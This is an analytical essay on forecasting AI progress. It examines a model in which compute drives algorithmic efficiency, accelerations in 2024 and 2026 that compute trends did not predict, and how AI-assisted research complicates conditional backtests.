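A driver model can improve most on a simple trend when compute growth changes, but the forecaster then has to decide what causes what. If compute growth halves, algorithms might keep improving at the old rate or slow down too. Past data can't show which, because compute and algorithms have improved together.

### A model in which compute also produces algorithms

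Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithms would slow down too. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F is a function that turns their product into a time horizon. E is experimental compute, which researchers use to test new methods. A larger λ means extra experiments help more. A larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as algorithms improve.

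Dividing the second equation by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

where growth means the yearly growth of the logarithm. After a change in compute growth, efficiency growth would move halfway to its new rate within months. If developers also keep splitting their compute between training and experiments in the same proportion, then

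growth of time horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the indirect effect of more experiments. If e and λ/β are constant, halving compute growth halves time-horizon growth. A forecaster doesn't need to know the two values separately, because past horizon growth divided by past compute growth gives the whole factor.

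Whitfill and colleagues checked whether e is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. For Qwen, they inferred time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. They fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark. Compute explained most of the variation left after accounting for the intercepts, with an R² of 0.906.

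The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had relatively little text for its size. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949. The corrected slope, e, is about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long when algorithms don't change.

This is reasonable support for the first equation, although it comes from only two families. It doesn't test the second equation, in which experimental compute produces better algorithms. The slowdown in algorithmic progress comes entirely from that equation, and other assumptions fit the past data just as well. The table shows what three of them imply if compute growth slows from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale.

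| What drives algorithmic progress | Fall in time-horizon growth |
| --- | --- |
| Experimental compute alone | 50% |
| Experimental compute and researchers, with staff still growing 1.6-fold a year | About 45% |
| Neither: efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year whatever happens to compute | 28% |

The second row is a rough estimate by Whitfill and colleagues, based on OpenAI's past staff growth. The third row uses their estimate of past efficiency growth, which has a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold. In these estimates, adding human researchers changes little, but making algorithmic progress independent of compute removes almost half of the slowdown.

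### A slowdown from about 2028

To turn the rule into dates, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past research and training compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They then estimated its future compute from the company's own spending projections, assuming that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. In this projection, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

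AI agents then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the progress needed comes after the slowdown. If growth halved at the start of 2028, for example, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would arrive one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 would arrive four years late.

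The dates also depend on the shape of F. A curve that bends slightly downwards (R² of 0.972) fits the Llama and Qwen data a little better than a straight line does. With that curve, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability comes seven years late instead of two. The two shapes fit almost equally well, so a forecaster who reports only the straight-line delay leaves out much of the uncertainty.

Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative, and their web tool lets users enter other compute paths. OpenAI's projections date from 2025, and money for compute may have grown faster since. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Todd, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in the first part of 2026.

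### The scenario against 2026 data

Nobody can check the delays yet, because the projected slowdown hasn't happened. But the rule also implies that if compute keeps its past growth rate until 2028, the time horizon should keep its old pace until then, and it has already sped up. In METR's revised data, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. Under the rule, compute growth would have had to rise from fivefold to almost 30-fold a year to produce that acceleration, but OpenAI's spending on research compute less than doubled in 2025.

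The faster pace also brings the milestones forward. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 91 times as long. If the horizon triples each year, it reaches one month in 4.1 years, in 2029, the same as the trend date in the scenario. If it grows tenfold each year, it gets there in just under two years, in spring 2027. If the faster pace holds, a slowdown in 2028 would come too late to delay one-month tasks at 50% reliability, and would mainly affect horizons of about a working year or more.

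One possible reason for the failure is that the model leaves out research labour, on the assumption that experiments rather than people limit progress. That assumption also rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up AI research without more compute.

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR's central estimate is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration (reported in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If AI assistance is the main cause, as METR tentatively concludes, then a shortage of research labour had been limiting progress.

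Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. If compute and algorithms have each contributed half of past progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace without faster compute growth. If labour and experimental compute matter equally to research, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must increase ninefold. Allowing for other splits, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times, then raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

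The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra's calculation assumes rather than shows that AI labour caused the doubling, and people tend to be poor judges of their own productivity.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes more narrowly that the speed-up counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth also accelerates. It doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the pace at several times today's. METR's finding also doesn't fully test the model it seems to contradict, because METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, while the model's driver is training and experimental compute together. If Anthropic's experimental compute grew much faster than before, as Tadepalli's analysis suggests it may have, part of the speed-up is consistent with the original equations.

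In the version of the model that includes researchers, if compute growth halves from fivefold a year, effective research labour must grow about 8.4-fold a year to keep the time horizon on its old trend. A single tenfold gain from AI assistance would prevent a slowdown for about a year, so AI would have to add a similar gain every year to prevent one for longer.

### The acceleration of 2024

Some changes in the pace of AI progress were not foreseeable from trends in compute. The forecast in the September 2024 backtest by Ho and colleagues was slightly too low, and every model that set a new record after the cut-off was a reasoning model, such as o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

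A line with one bend, fitted later to the whole record, changes slope in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. Extending the earlier slope from that point would have underestimated capability by 0.34 units after one year, or about six months of progress at the new pace. The September backtest probably missed by less because its data already included some months of faster progress.

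Epoch AI finds nearly the same break on its own index, the ECI, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. It also finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon that October. Reasoning models can't be the whole explanation for a break in April, because OpenAI didn't release its first one until September. The best ECI score rose only from 125.8 in March 2023 to 127.3 in April 2024, but Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 132.3 that May. However, the error ranges around these three scores span about 9 to 18 points, so nobody can date the break to a particular month.

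Compute would not have helped a forecaster predict the acceleration. With Ho and colleagues' average slope of 0.168, the extra 0.34 units a year would have required compute growth to jump from fivefold to about 37-fold a year, and it did not come close to that. Pre-training loss would not have helped either, because GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss. Algorithmic efficiency did jump, but outsiders calculate it from capability scores, so they could detect the jump only after those scores had risen.

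The useful information was probably inside OpenAI, where staff who saw the early results of training models to reason could have raised their forecasts months before the release. No public data series recorded how much compute developers put into reinforcement learning or how many tokens their unreleased models used to answer questions.

Alternatively, forecasters can watch the outcome itself for a change of pace. Ho and colleagues tested this on artificial data and could detect a doubling of pace within two to three months when the noise was moderate. But the method also raised an alarm in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. The method also wouldn't have raised an alarm in 2024, even with the full record, because the result, 1.95, was just below their threshold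 of 2.

In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and scoring it on later data. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, scored best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. The two lines describe what happened well, but nobody could have drawn the second before reasoning models existed. The three measures lean towards mathematics and programming. The fourth, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

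### The fall in pre-training loss in 2026

Two years later, a driver departed from its trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, analyses the losses of 13 models OpenAI trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out sample of the company's code. Log-perplexity, the form of loss OpenAI published, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

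Standard scaling laws instead imply a gradual slowdown. In the scaling law used earlier to correct for over-training, the removable part of a well-balanced model's loss is proportional to compute^(−0.175). If compute grows fivefold each year, the removable part therefore shrinks by about a quarter each year. Starting at 0.40, it falls by 0.10 in the first year, 0.07 in the second and 0.06 in the third. For the loss to fall faster each year, developers have to increase compute at a rising rate, find better methods or data, or combine these.

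In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't involve a lasting change in the pace of research. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described its model of around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pre-training problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements and use computing capacity that was already available.

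The data fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Combining METR's two slopes gives an average fall of about 0.045 a year from 2022 to November 2026, which is twice the earlier rate rather than seven times it. A forecaster who treats the recent fall as catching up would expect a fall closer to 0.045 than to 0.156 over the next year. OpenAI's chief scientist, by contrast, thinks AI could help produce a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027. There are too few models since February to decide between these views, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small.

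The outcome may not have followed the driver, which matters even more for a forecast of capability. In a note of December 5, METR researchers tried to explain why the loss of OpenAI's models had broken its trend while the ECI and METR's own index had not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens. METR says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

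In 2024, capability growth sped up while loss barely moved, and in 2026 loss fell sharply without a matching break in these indices. A line fitted to loss and capability before either date would have forecast later capability badly, even if the forecaster had known the true later losses. Kaplan recommends loss for the narrower purpose of forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training and before reinforcement learning.

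### When capability changes its own drivers

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, so algorithmic efficiency is partly a result of capability. Davidson divides this feedback loop into three stages: a more capable model supplies more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces a more capable model. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how strongly each stage responds. Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence about the first stage but only slight evidence about the second, where a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold research back.

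A forecast can include this loop and still be wrong. The AI Futures Project built its model around the loop, but less than three months before METR's assessment, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's estimates imply a factor of 1.7. They now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, whereas the most optimistic of them had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

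They estimated the new date in several ways. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending the growth in researchers' self-reported productivity gives mid-2028. They also ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI's speed-up reached 1.7 in November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 excluded many of the fastest runs and moved the median later.

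These methods are less independent than they seem, since METR's assessment was the largest single influence on the forecasts. According to Lorica's summary, METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress.

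Such differences between companies would fit a suggestion by the LessWrong user nostalgebraist that Anthropic's acceleration could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI's models had a year earlier. In a comment on the METR assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist separates the ECI record by developer. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace of improvement in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's progress was fairly steady before and after its one doubling.

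If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should now stay roughly constant. If AI labour is the cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, unless limited compute or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas holds it back. METR's conclusion deserves some extra weight because its researchers saw internal evidence that Anthropic redacted, but outsiders can't check it. A further rise in 2027 without a new training method would favour the AI labour explanation. Until then, a forecaster has good reason to give both explanations some probability.

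The loop also changes what a conditional forecast can show. Suppose compute adds 0.25 units of capability a year and algorithms add 0.30 in the first year. Each unit of capability gained since the start then raises the algorithms' yearly contribution by 0.30. The table compares this invented case with one in which compute adds half as much.

| Year | Gain from algorithms, normal compute | Total gain so far | Gain from algorithms, slower compute | Total gain so far |
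| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 1.27 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 2.19 | 0.59 | 1.70 |

With normal compute, a forecaster who expects algorithms to keep adding 0.30 a year predicts a total gain of 1.65, which is too low by 0.54, or about a year of progress at the starting pace. A conditional backtest that uses the true algorithmic gains has no error. But the algorithmic gain of 0.68 in the third year depends on how capable the models became in the first two, so the backtest's inputs already contain information about the outcome it is meant to predict. This is true even if someone measures efficiency in controlled experiments, without using benchmark scores.

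Scenario forecasts have a related problem when they set compute and efficiency separately, because they can describe a combination that would never occur. Suppose the forecaster keeps the algorithmic gains from the normal case and lowers only the contribution from compute. The forecast for the third year is then 1.82, but the true figure is 1.70, because weaker models would have contributed less to research and the algorithmic gains would have been smaller too.

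The better test gives the model only what the loop doesn't determine within the test period, such as the chips a company had already ordered and the staff it had already hired. The model then has to calculate AI's share of the research labour from its own forecast of capability, one year at a time. Small errors will grow as each year's forecast feeds into the next, so the model will score worse than it would if given the true efficiency figures, but the test will give a more realistic estimate of how far ahead it can forecast. Over longer periods, compute should be part of the loop too, because better AI models bring in revenue that pays for more chips.
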